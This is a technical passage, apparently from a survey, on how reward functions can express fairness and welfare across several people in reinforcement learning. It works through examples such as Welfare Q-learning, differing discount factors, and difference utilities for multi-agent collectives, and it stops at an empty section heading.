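To see why, we can describe each policy by a list of numbers that says how often, on average and with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Ann's expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers, with her rewards as the weights. The same is true of Bob's expected return and of the expected return under the combined reward. Suppose two policies give Ann the same expected return, and also give Bob the same expected return. The objective has to rank these policies equally, so they must also have the same expected return under the combined reward. By linear algebra, the combined reward must then rank policies in the same way as a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's rewards.

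This is very close to Harsanyi's theorem. Expected returns correspond to expected utilities, and the requirement that the objective depend only on people's expected returns corresponds to Pareto indifference. As in the proof from Pareto indifference alone, some weights may be negative. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's, because Harsanyi considers every possible gamble between outcomes, whereas a robot can produce only the gambles its environment allows, and because there may be infinitely many possible runs.

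The theorem rules out most of the alternatives to the sum. Suppose that at the start of a run the robot can take one action that leads to returns of (10, 0) or another that leads to (0, 10). If it tosses a coin, the expected returns are (5, 5). Under any single reward, the toss is worth exactly the average of the two actions, so it can't be better than both. But two of the objectives that Skalse and Abate consider rank it above both:

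- Maximin ranks policies by the lowest expected return, which is 5 for the toss and 0 for either action.
- A threshold objective counts how many people reach some minimum. If the minimum is 4, the toss gets two people there and either action gets only one.

A lexicographic objective, which gives Bob's return absolute priority over Ann's, fails for a different reason. Suppose the robot can give Ann 10, give Bob 1, or do nothing. A policy that helps Bob with a tiny probability ε and otherwise does nothing must rank above giving Ann 10. If a weighted sum gives Ann a weight of 1, Bob's weight must exceed 10/ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, no weight is large enough. Skalse and Abate prove that none of these objectives can be expressed as a reward except in special cases, such as when one person is always the worst off.

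These results assume that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks every policy correctly. If the reward only has to rank the best policy first, Bob's priority is no longer a problem, because any weight above 10 makes the robot help Bob for certain. A reward can make any single policy the best if that policy always takes the same action in the same state, as with the robot that only twitches. But to write this reward we must already know what the robot should do in every situation, and the point of giving it a goal was to let it work that out. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in complicated environments, so how the reward ranks the other policies matters too.

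The weaker requirement doesn't help with maximin. If tossing the coin is among the best policies under some Markov reward, then giving everything to Ann is just as good, and so is giving everything to Bob. A Markov reward therefore can't make tossing the coin the only best policy.

A second theorem shows that a Markov reward generally can't represent a prioritarian utility that transforms Ann's and Bob's returns separately by a curve. This is true even when there is only one person. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all histories the same way, the return from one is a linear function of the return from the other. The square root of Ann's return ranks histories the same way as the return itself, but it isn't a linear function of it, so it can't be the return from any Markov reward. There are exceptions in some environments, for instance if all the reward arrives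 at the end of a run. But the designer then needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one.

The same limitation affects goals about what is possible, such as always being *able* to return to the starting point. Skalse and Abate show that we can translate such a goal into an ordinary reward for any one known environment, but that usually no single reward works in all environments. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power raises the same difficulty because it depends on what people could achieve.

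### Putting off work

The weighted sum works only if everyone has the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of how it can fail when discount factors differ. An agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives it 0.5 units of pleasure, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives it 0.3 units of achievement, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted pleasure and achievement.

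| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Playing today is worth 0.5 and working today is worth 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth only 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent faces the same choice again. If it values plans in the same way each day, it ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

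No Markov reward can prevent this and still make the agent play on the first day. The agent's situation is the same every day, so if playing is best on one day, it is best every day.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He lets individuals have any preferences that satisfy expected utility theory and dynamic consistency, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options is the same as tomorrow's. No combined preference can then satisfy those two conditions and Pareto indifference while also making every individual matter.

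In outline, the proof uses Harsanyi's theorem to write the combined value as a weighted sum of individual values. Suppose two plans for tomorrow differ only in how good they are for Ann, by an amount D. If Ann's weight is w, the difference is worth wD tomorrow. Ann discounts it by her own factor, γ(Ann), so today it should be worth w × γ(Ann) × D. But the combined preference also has a discount factor, γ, which makes the difference worth γ × wD today. Therefore γ = γ(Ann). The same argument with Bob gives γ = γ(Bob), which is impossible if Ann's and Bob's discount factors differ. If everyone has the same factor, there is no contradiction, and the sums can be swapped as before.

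To avoid the contradiction, Pitis lets the weights change over time. At each step, we multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor and divide by the combined discount factor. Suppose the combined factor is 0.9 and both weights start at 1. The weight on work stays at 1, but the weight on play falls to 0.56 after one day and 0.31 after two. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second, play is worth only 0.28, so the agent switches to work and keeps working from then on. The rewards now depend on how much time has passed, but they become Markov again if we add one number per objective to the state.

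The agent now sticks to its plan, perhaps too firmly. If the two objectives belong to an impatient person and a patient one, the impatient person's relative weight falls to about 0.003 after ten days. The agent will then almost ignore that person, even if they still care just as much about each new day. Pitis recognises that the preferences of the first moment override all later ones, and proposes letting the weights gradually recover. In one of his examples, the agent comes to value an occasional day of play. With slow recovery, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's preferences on the first day, this plan is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 for playing once and then working for ever.

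### Different discount factors for different people

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, keep the sum of people's discounted payoffs as the objective and study which policies maximise it. In their main example, two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their discounted payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

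| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand at once, and Bob would prefer never to expand. The total is highest if they wait two years, although they receive the same amounts of money throughout and nothing about the hotel changes while they wait. Each time they wait another year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, as measured in the year they decide. Waiting therefore raises the total until Alice's weight is at least 2.5 times Bob's. Because her discount factor is twice his, her weight relative to his doubles every year, from 1 to 2 and then to 4, so it passes 2.5 after two years.

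A policy that depends only on the state of the hotel can't wait for two years and then expand. Expanding with probability ¼ each year gives a total of 13.7, which is better than expanding at once or never expanding, but worse than waiting two years. Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far, and that we can find it efficiently if the discount factors aren't too close together. Requiring a policy without memory makes the problem harder to solve and gives a worse result.

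It is less clear that a utilitarian should use Alice's and Bob's own discount factors. Those factors describe how Alice and Bob feel about waiting, not how good their lives are. If dates don't matter in themselves, as Sidgwick held, a year of Bob's life ten years from now counts as much as the same year of Alice's, however impatient Bob is. We might still discount both by the same factor to allow for the risk that the run ends early, which would make the swap valid again. Pitis leaves open a similar possibility, that there is an objective rate of time preference. But someone who wants W to respect what people prefer, rather than what is good for them, can't dismiss their impatience so easily.

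### Rewards with more structure

Several recent papers keep the idea of a reward but relax some part of its usual form. If we give up continuity, the reward can be a list of numbers in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops this for agents that consider any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, worse than every safe alternative. A single number cannot represent this preference, so the reward has two, one for safety and one for everything else. The agent compares policies by the probability of staying safe and uses the other reward only to break ties. In one example, the agent gives up a high reward on one side of a grid because the route there is more dangerous, but goes for that reward when it starts where both routes are equally dangerous.

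This is enough for a fixed order of priority, such as Bob before Ann, but not for leximin, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. Leximin treats (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good, but if it ranks policies by their expected returns, it prefers a coin toss between the two to either one. This preference violates independence, which Shakerinava and colleagues still assume.

We can also leave the rewards alone and change how we combine them over time. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) covers rules such as the maximum and the mean as well as the discounted sum. For example, an agent can judge a life by its best moment. If nothing is left to chance, it can do this by working backwards from the end, where the value from any step onwards is the larger of the current reward and the value from the next step. Under this rule, our improving and declining lives are equally good, since both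 reach 8, but a life that stays at 7 is worse than either.

The discount factor can also take other forms. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a single number is often too crude to describe time preference, and trains learners with more general kinds of discounting. Learners that properly accounted for how the discount changes over time reached high returns faster than those that didn't. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the whole past and gives conditions under which an agent can still calculate the value of a plan one step at a time.

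Abel and Ho also describe an agent that keeps a running total, or stock, of what it has received so far and uses it to choose its actions. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues explored this idea in 2025. Such an agent can pursue goals that no weighted sum of rewards can express, such as keeping its return within a certain range. A robot that kept one total for Ann and another for Bob could track which of them had received less so far.

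## Fair objectives that no per-step reward expresses

Suppose the robot buys dessert for Ann and Bob once a week for two weeks. Cake gives Ann 1 unit of utility and Bob nothing, and ice cream does the reverse. In the first week the shop has only one of the two desserts, each with probability ½, and in the second week it has both. The designer wants to maximise Nash welfare, the geometric mean of their utilities. In the second week the robot should therefore buy whichever dessert it didn't buy in the first, because utilities of (1, 1) have a Nash welfare of 1, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a Nash welfare of 0. But the shop looks the same in the second week whichever dessert the robot bought first. A stationary policy, which depends only on the present state, is therefore right only half the time, and its expected Nash welfare is 0.5 instead of 1.

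Fan and colleagues show that the loss from using a stationary policy can grow with the number of people. In their example, chance first gives 1 unit to one of n people. The agent then gives 1 unit to everybody except one person. If it leaves out the person who already has 1, everyone ends up with 1. Any other choice leaves somebody with nothing, so Nash welfare is 0. A stationary policy picks the right person with probability 1/n, so with 20 people its expected Nash welfare is 5% of the maximum.

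### Averaging before or after applying W

If W is a curved function of people's returns, the designer must also decide how to handle chance. Let G be the list of everyone's returns in one run, and let E denote the expected value.

- Expected welfare, E[W(G)], applies W to each run and then averages the results.
- Welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]), averages each person's returns first and then applies W.

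Expected welfare and the welfare of expected utilities are equal if W, the function that combines individual utilities, is a sum. Fan and colleagues show that they can differ for Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities. They compare a coin toss that gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0 with a sure outcome that gives each person slightly less than 0.5. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so it ranks higher by the welfare of expected utilities. It ranks lower by expected welfare, because one person gets 0 however the coin lands, which makes Nash welfare 0.

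| Policy | E[G] | W(E[G]) | E[W(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.49, 0.49) for certain | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every run. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) say that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness, because W isn't linear, and that a designer must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns.

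This argument is weak, since W is equally non-linear in both objectives. Siddique and colleagues also train for the objective they reject. Their method rewards each step by how much it raises W, and they prove that these rewards add up, on average, to expected welfare. They treat this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but the two are equal only in special cases. Suppose W counts the worse-off person's return twice and the better-off person's once. The coin toss then scores 1.5 on their stated objective and 1 on the one they train for. The sure outcome scores 1.47 on both, so which policy is better depends on the objective.

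### What each choice commits the designer to

A designer who maximises expected welfare judges fairness ex post, by the returns people actually get, and will sometimes choose a policy that gives everyone a lower expected return, as the sure outcome does. A designer who maximises the welfare of expected returns judges fairness ex ante, by the return each person can expect beforehand. This designer counts a chance of a benefit as a share of it, even for someone who loses the toss and never gets another chance.

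Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest choosing according to how often the policy will run. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so it can average first, but a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how it turns out that one time.

This is sensible advice if the repeated runs serve the same people. If Ann and Bob toss the coin 100 times, each will probably receive about 50, and the expected Nash welfare of their totals is about 49.75. The sure outcome gives them 49 each, so the toss is better on both objectives. But if every toss involves two new people, half of them still end up with nothing. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as one run, and the designer should make a run long enough to include everything the same people will receive.

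Hall and colleagues compare the objectives in a simulation of a bus operator with four spare buses to divide between a city and a suburb. Suburban demand is constant, while city demand switches at random between moderate and high. Welfare, W, is the smaller of the two areas' savings in waiting time over a week. A policy that maximises the welfare of expected returns makes the two areas nearly equal in a typical week, but leaves a large gap if city demand happens to be high every day. A policy that maximises expected welfare tracks what each area has gained and compensates the one that is behind, so the gap is much smaller in both kinds of week.

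*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that average reward and the average number of ethical violations can't show whether an agent behaves acceptably in each run or makes up for bad runs with good ones. To find out, we have to look at how the results vary from run to run.

Mertens and colleagues think a designer may need more than one timescale at once. In their example, three employees with different skills share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most dangerous task gives the most skilled employee an average dose of 17.5 a day and the next most skilled 28. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25, so judged by daily dose alone, it seems safest to give this task to the most skilled employee every day. After 30 days, however, that employee has received 525, and harm from the monthly total rises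 around 400. Sharing the task lowers the highest monthly total but exposes someone else to a risky daily dose. A responsible employer has to consider the daily dose, the monthly total and the average over many months.

### How hard the two objectives are to compute

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is hard even when the environment is deterministic. Suppose an agent hands out indivisible goods one at a time among several people, and each person's return is the total value to them of the goods they receive. Finding the best policy then means finding the division of goods with the highest Nash welfare, which earlier work had shown to be APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed factor of the best result. The hardness applies to the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good solutions to many practical problems.

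The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximise when the environment is small and fully known. As in Skalse and Abate's proof, each person's expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the environment puts only linear constraints on these frequencies. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) uses this to compute the best policies efficiently by linear programming. Hall and colleagues give similar methods, including a convex program for Nash welfare.

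Ordinary learning methods struggle with both objectives, for different reasons. Suppose the robot can take three actions, with returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The best policy for the welfare of expected returns is to toss a coin between the first and the last, because the expected returns are then (5, 5), with a product of 25. For expected welfare, (4, 4) is best, because its product is 16 and the others have a product of 9. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty using an example with the same products. With the welfare of expected returns, we can't evaluate an action by itself, since giving Ann 9 is a good idea only if the policy gives Bob 9 equally often. With expected welfare, the best action depends on the past. If Ann already has 2, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the robot should favour Bob.

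If the environment is unknown, the agent has to estimate expected returns from experience. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the obvious way to improve a policy step by step is then biased, because applying a curved function to a few noisy returns gives the wrong answer on average. More complicated algorithms can correct this bias.

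Mandal and Gan prove bounds on the total shortfall, relative to the best policy, that an agent accumulates while it learns. For the minimum and for rank-weighted sums, their upper bound doesn't depend on the number of people, n. For Nash welfare, it grows in proportion to n·Hⁿ⁺¹, where H is the number of steps in a run, and they prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable. But they measure Nash welfare by the product of n returns, which can be as large as Hⁿ, and as a share of that maximum the upper bound grows only in proportion to n.

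### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state. Their table contains a separate forecast for each person. The program also keeps running totals of what everyone has received so far in the current run. At each step it does the following:

1. It usually takes the action for which W is highest when it adds the forecasts to the running totals. Occasionally it takes a random action in order to explore.
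2. It observes what each person receives and what the next state is.
3. It finds the action in the next state whose forecasts have the highest W by themselves, ignoring the running totals.
4. It moves the old forecasts part of the way towards the rewards it has just observed plus the discounted forecasts for that next action.
5. It adds the new rewards to the running totals, discounted according to how many steps have passed.

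For example, suppose Ann has received 3 and Bob 1, and two actions are forecast to add (2, 0) and (0, 2). Without discounting, the first action leads to totals of (5, 1), with a Nash welfare of about 2.2, and the second leads to (3, 3), with a Nash welfare of 3. The program therefore chooses the second action, which helps Bob.

Step 3 keeps the table small but makes the forecasts inaccurate. Suppose the actions in the next state lead to (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9). The first two have a Nash welfare of 0 by themselves, so the program forecasts (0.9, 0.9). But if it arrives there with Ann ahead by 2 to 0, it will choose (0, 2) and finish with (2, 2). The forecast is then too low, and may lead the program to avoid that state. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee the best policy.

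Their proof that the table converges relies on each update bringing any two tables closer together. This step seems to fail when two actions are nearly tied. Forecasts of (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same Nash welfare, so a tiny change in either can change which one the program copies. Two almost identical tables can then differ by nearly 3 after one update, before discounting.

The method did well in two simulated environments. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time on several routes, and each route counts as a person. In the second, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords, which appear and disappear at random, and each kind of resource counts as a person. Fan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and compared Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives:

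- a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare
- a mixture that serves one person for a fixed time, then the next, and so on
- a stationary policy that uses the same table as Welfare Q-learning but ignores the running totals

Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both environments. In the taxi test, the weighted sum produced the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. The mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning after a search for the best switching time, 227 steps. It did less well at gathering resources because it passed by useful items while concentrating on another kind.

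The agent maximizing the weighted sum also collected few swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords instead of gems. Welfare Q-learning collected roughly the same mixture as before, as we would expect because Nash welfare is scale-invariant. It learned more slowly as the number of people grew.

### Putting the running totals in the state

The exact way to maximise expected welfare is to make the running totals part of the state. The designer can then reward each step by how much it raises W. If R is the list of totals so far and r is the list of new rewards, the agent receives

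W(R + r) − W(R).

When each step's reward is the change in W, the rewards over a run add up to the final W minus the starting W. This is an ordinary Markov reward in the enlarged state. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, Ann has 10, Bob has 2, and the robot can give 1 more to either of them. If W counts the worse-off person's total twice and the better-off person's once, helping Ann earns a reward of 1 and helping Bob earns 2. If Ann had 2 and Bob had 10, the rewards would be swapped.

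The drawback is the number of states. If each person's total can take 100 values, the state space becomes 10,000 times larger with two people and 10²⁰ times larger with ten. Welfare Q-learning avoids this by using the totals to choose actions without making a separate forecast for each combination of them. Most newer methods use neural networks, which can generalise from the totals they were trained on to similar ones but aren't guaranteed to do so correctly. Hall and colleagues add that a society may not want to remember everything. If how it shared out a resource ten years ago shouldn't matter now, older amounts should gradually count for less in the running totals.

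Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network for many different rank-weighted sums, so that users can choose the weights afterwards. They compare a stationary version, a version with running totals, and a version that can also randomise. In their example, Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, and the robot can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off, (5, 5) scores higher if we count only what the robot adds, by 5 to 2, but (0, 10) scores higher if we include what Ann and Bob already have, by 10 to 7.

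They tested these versions on managing populations of sea otters and abalone, gathering resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. All three versions had higher welfare scores than three existing methods, and in the first test, remembering the totals improved the score further. They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a method finds a better and wider range of trade-offs. The version that randomises scored 24.4 in the resource test, against 17.5 for the best existing method. In the other two tests its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

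These results are hard to interpret because the paper's stated objective is the welfare of expected returns. Hall and colleagues explain that this objective never requires memory of past rewards, since some policy that depends only on the state and the time can match the expected returns of any policy with memory. The running totals may have helped the network to learn, but the theoretical reason for including them applies to a different objective, expected welfare.

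AETDICE can maximise either objective, or a combination of the two, from a fixed set of recorded runs. An earlier method, *FairDICE* (2025), did this for the welfare of expected returns. For expected welfare, Kim and colleagues include the running totals in the state, and for the welfare of expected returns they optimise how often the policy visits each state. By combining these techniques, a designer can, for example, average the square root of each person's return across runs and then maximise the lowest average. This objective protects Ann and Bob from risk individually, but its value doesn't depend on whether they do badly in the same runs or in different ones.

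### When everyone is in the same position

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, found a case in which the welfare of expected returns can be maximised without a special reward. Suppose all the participants are interchangeable, like identical taxis in one fleet. Given any policy, we can shuffle the participants' names at random before the run starts, which makes everyone's expected return equal to the old average. This can't lower W if W is concave and ignores who is who. The designer can therefore maximise the plain average, as long as the policy treats participants in the same situation alike. Fairness comes from this restriction on the policy, since the reward doesn't depend on who benefits.

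The program also now has to track only how many participants are in each state, rather than the state of each one. For five machines, each in one of three conditions, this reduces 243 arrangements to 21 sets of counts. In a test with a limited budget for replacing worn-out machines, Tu and colleagues' method came within 1% of the best possible rank-weighted score for two machines. For five machines it was 6% below the best, or 4% if they trained it on fleets of several sizes.

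The guarantee covers only expected returns, so one taxi driver may still earn far more than another in a particular run. The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) counts as perfectly fair by this test because both individuals have the same expected return, even though one of them always gets 0.

### The price in total return

Siddique and colleagues' inference-time method is meant to make an existing program fairer without retraining it. A second, smaller network learns from recorded runs how much each action is likely to raise W, given the state and the running totals. When the original program chooses an action, the method increases the probability of actions that the second network scores highly. The method needs each person's reward separately, even if the original program learned only from the total.

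One of its tests uses a simulated farm with four crops, each counted as a person. The table gives the total harvest for three standard learning algorithms, with the harvest of the worst-off crop in brackets.

| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Adjusted afterwards | Trained on a rank-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 804 (0.03) | 483 (52) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 695 (0.02) | 614 (0.00) |
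| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 639 (0.22) | 619 (0.05) |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the adjusted programs are both fair and efficient, but the worst-off crop still gets almost nothing, and the only program that gives it a substantial harvest has the lowest total in the table. The increase in the total also doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without reducing the total. If the original programs had maximised the total, no adjustment could have raised it, so they must have been poorly trained. The method did better in the test with otters and abalone, where the adjusted programs had the highest minimum populations.

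Hall and colleagues measured how much fair objectives raise total cost in a simulation of households that share a power grid. The controller plans several hours ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Compared with minimising total cost, maximising Nash welfare raised total cost by 4%, and minimising the largest individual cost raised it by 13%. When they reduced the capacity of a power line in one test, the household most affected did worse under minimising the largest individual cost than under minimising total cost, although the first rule is meant to protect whoever is worst off.

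Such a controller can fail when each new plan postpones the same household's compensation. For example, suppose a robot plans to buy cake this week and ice cream for Bob next week. If it starts the plan over every Monday without remembering what it bought, it will never buy Bob's ice cream.

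## Dividing a world utility among many learning agents

Engineers also face the reverse of the problem of one robot serving several people, in which many programs share one goal. Suppose a thousand delivery robots serve a city, and the designer has chosen a world utility, G. A single program controlling every robot would have far too many combinations of moves to learn about, so each robot has to learn for itself, and the designer must give each one a number to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this number the agent's private utility.

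A designer can give a robot any private utility, and all that matters is whether G rises when the robot pursues it. This utility doesn't measure anyone's well-being, unlike Ann's, which measured how good a world is for her and which a designer couldn't choose. Wolpert and Tumer note that governments have less freedom than a robot's designer. Anti-trust law can change what a company gains from a monopoly, but it has to work with goals that people already have.

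### Factoredness and learnability

One of Wolpert and Tumer's two requirements is that the system be factored, which means that if one agent changes its move while the others keep theirs, that agent's private utility rises exactly when the world utility G rises.

A weaker condition is that any change which raises every private utility also raises G. This resembles the Pareto principle, and it always holds if the private utilities add up to G. Wolpert and Tumer use rush-hour traffic to show that agents can meet this condition and still lower G by pursuing their own utilities. If G is minus the total travel time, anything that gets every driver home sooner raises G. But a driver who joins a crowded motorway may save himself five minutes while delaying the others by an hour in total, which lowers G.

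The other requirement is learnability, which is how much an agent's private utility depends on its own move relative to everyone else's moves. When learnability is low, the agent can hardly tell whether its move made a difference.

The simplest scheme is to give every agent the world utility G as its own utility. This is factored, but it has low learnability when there are many agents. Suppose G is the number of parcels that 100 robots deliver in an hour, and each robot is still trying routes at random, half of which fail. One robot's choice changes G by 1, while the choices of the other 99 make G vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The robot would have to try a good route and a bad one about 200 times each before the difference in average G was twice its standard error.

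A private utility can't always be both perfectly learnable and factored. Suppose two robots are moving a table, and G is 1 if they push in the same direction and −1 if they don't. A perfectly learnable utility for one robot would depend only on that robot's own push. But whether pushing left raises G depends on what the other robot does, so no such utility is factored.

### The difference utility

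Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to pay each agent the difference that its move makes. If zᵢ is agent i's move, z₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's moves, and cᵢ is some fixed default move, such as staying at home, then the agent's difference utility is

Dᵢ = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The proof that this is factored takes two lines:

1. If only agent i changes its move, G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ) stays the same, because it doesn't depend on zᵢ.
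2. Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as G, and rises exactly when G rises.

Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. In the parcel example, a robot's difference utility is 1 if it delivers its parcel and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the other 99 do.

Suppose a night at a bar is worth 4 with two guests but only 3 with three, because the bar is small. If the guests share the value equally, two guests get 2 each. A third guest gets 1 for coming and 0 for staying at home, so he comes, and the value of the night falls. His difference utility for coming is 3 − 4 = −1, so an agent that maximises it stays at home.

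Factoredness only covers changes by one agent at a time. With three guests at the bar, each has a difference utility of −1, and if all three react by staying at home, the night has a value of zero. If agents take turns, every improvement for one of them raises G, so with finitely many combinations of moves they must eventually run out of improvements. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that these improvements are exactly the same under difference utilities as they would be if every agent received G.

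The agents may still stop at a poor outcome. Suppose two robots can lift a piano together, and G is 8 if both lift, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If neither is lifting, a robot that starts lifting alone lowers G to −12, so each robot's difference utility is higher if it doesn't lift.

### The bar experiments

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested these ideas on a larger version of the bar problem. Each week, 168 agents chose one of seven nights to attend. A night with x agents was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest, at about 2.2, when six agents attend. G was the sum of these values over all seven nights. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night, adjusted the estimate after every visit, and usually chose a night with a high estimate. The researchers compared three rewards and averaged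 the results over 50 runs. In a second version of the problem, only one night counted towards G.

| Reward for each agent | G in a typical run at week 2,000 | Weeks to converge, all nights counting | Weeks to converge, one night counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 | Got worse over time | Got worse over time |
| G | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Difference utility | 13.05 | About 200 | About 250 |

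The 168 agents were four times as many as were needed to have six at the bar on each of the seven nights, so the best solution was to let one night be overcrowded. The agents with difference utilities found this solution. Six of them came on each of six nights, and the other 132 came on the seventh. Agents that received equal shares spread out evenly, about 24 a night, which made every night bad. Their rewards met the weaker condition because they added up to G, but the agents still drove G down.

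Agents that received G eventually reached the best solution, but slowly. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the difference utility was about 11 times as learnable as G. As the number of agents increased, results with G got worse, while results with the difference utility hardly changed.

If the agents were people and each one's share of the night's value measured their well-being, the best solution would look less attractive. The 36 guests on the good nights would have about 0.37 each and the other 132 almost nothing, whereas an even spread would give everyone about 0.02. The even spread would therefore rank higher if G were the minimum of the individual utilities. Difference utilities help agents to maximise whatever G the designer chose, even if maximising it leaves most people with almost nothing.

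### What an additive G saves

An agent in the bar experiment could calculate its difference utility, Dᵢ, knowing only how many others came on the night it chose, whereas calculating G would have required the attendance on all seven nights. G is a sum over nights, and the other six nights contribute the same amount to both terms of Dᵢ, so they cancel. In general, if G is one function of the things an agent affects plus another function of everything else, the second function cancels, along with the noise it would have added.

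The same is true when G is a sum of people's well-being. A robot whose moves affect only Ann and Bob can calculate its contribution without knowing anything about Cara. This is a practical advantage of separability. If G is instead the minimum well-being, the difference utility is still factored, but the robot can't calculate it without knowing how well off Cara is.

Calculating an agent's contribution is also hard when its moves have lasting effects, because it seems to require working out how history would have gone without them. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by taking the actual history, resetting everything the agent affected to a fixed value, and calculating G for the result, even if that history is physically impossible. The system is still factored if the reset covers everything the agent affects. In practice the designer has to guess what that includes, but rough guesses can be good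 enough. In a simulated communication network, routers with difference utilities based on such guesses carried more traffic than routers that always knew the shortest paths.

Any default move keeps the difference utility factored, but some defaults leave less noise than others. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, subtract the average of G over all the agent's possible moves instead of its value for a single default. They tested this on choosing a set of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out, with a separate agent for each device deciding whether to include it. Agents with this utility outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20 with 1,000 devices, while agents that received G had difficulty learning at all. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* reports a test on packing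 20 items into as few bins as possible. With the same learning method, agents used an average of 3.32 bins with a difference utility and 7.84 with G.

Difference utilities needn't add up to G. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents who produce 4, 4 and 1 alone. The first two produce 11 together, either of them produces 8 with the third, and all three produce 14. Their difference utilities are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, because each agent gets full credit for what it adds to the others' work. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. If G is additive across agents, the two methods agree.

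Dividing exactly what the team produced can bring back the problem with equal shares. The three guests at the bar are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each guest 1 of the night's 3 units. The third guest then comes, and G falls. The Shapley value may be a fair way to divide a reward after the event, but it isn't generally factored, so it can give agents the wrong incentive.

### Learning the division from a team reward

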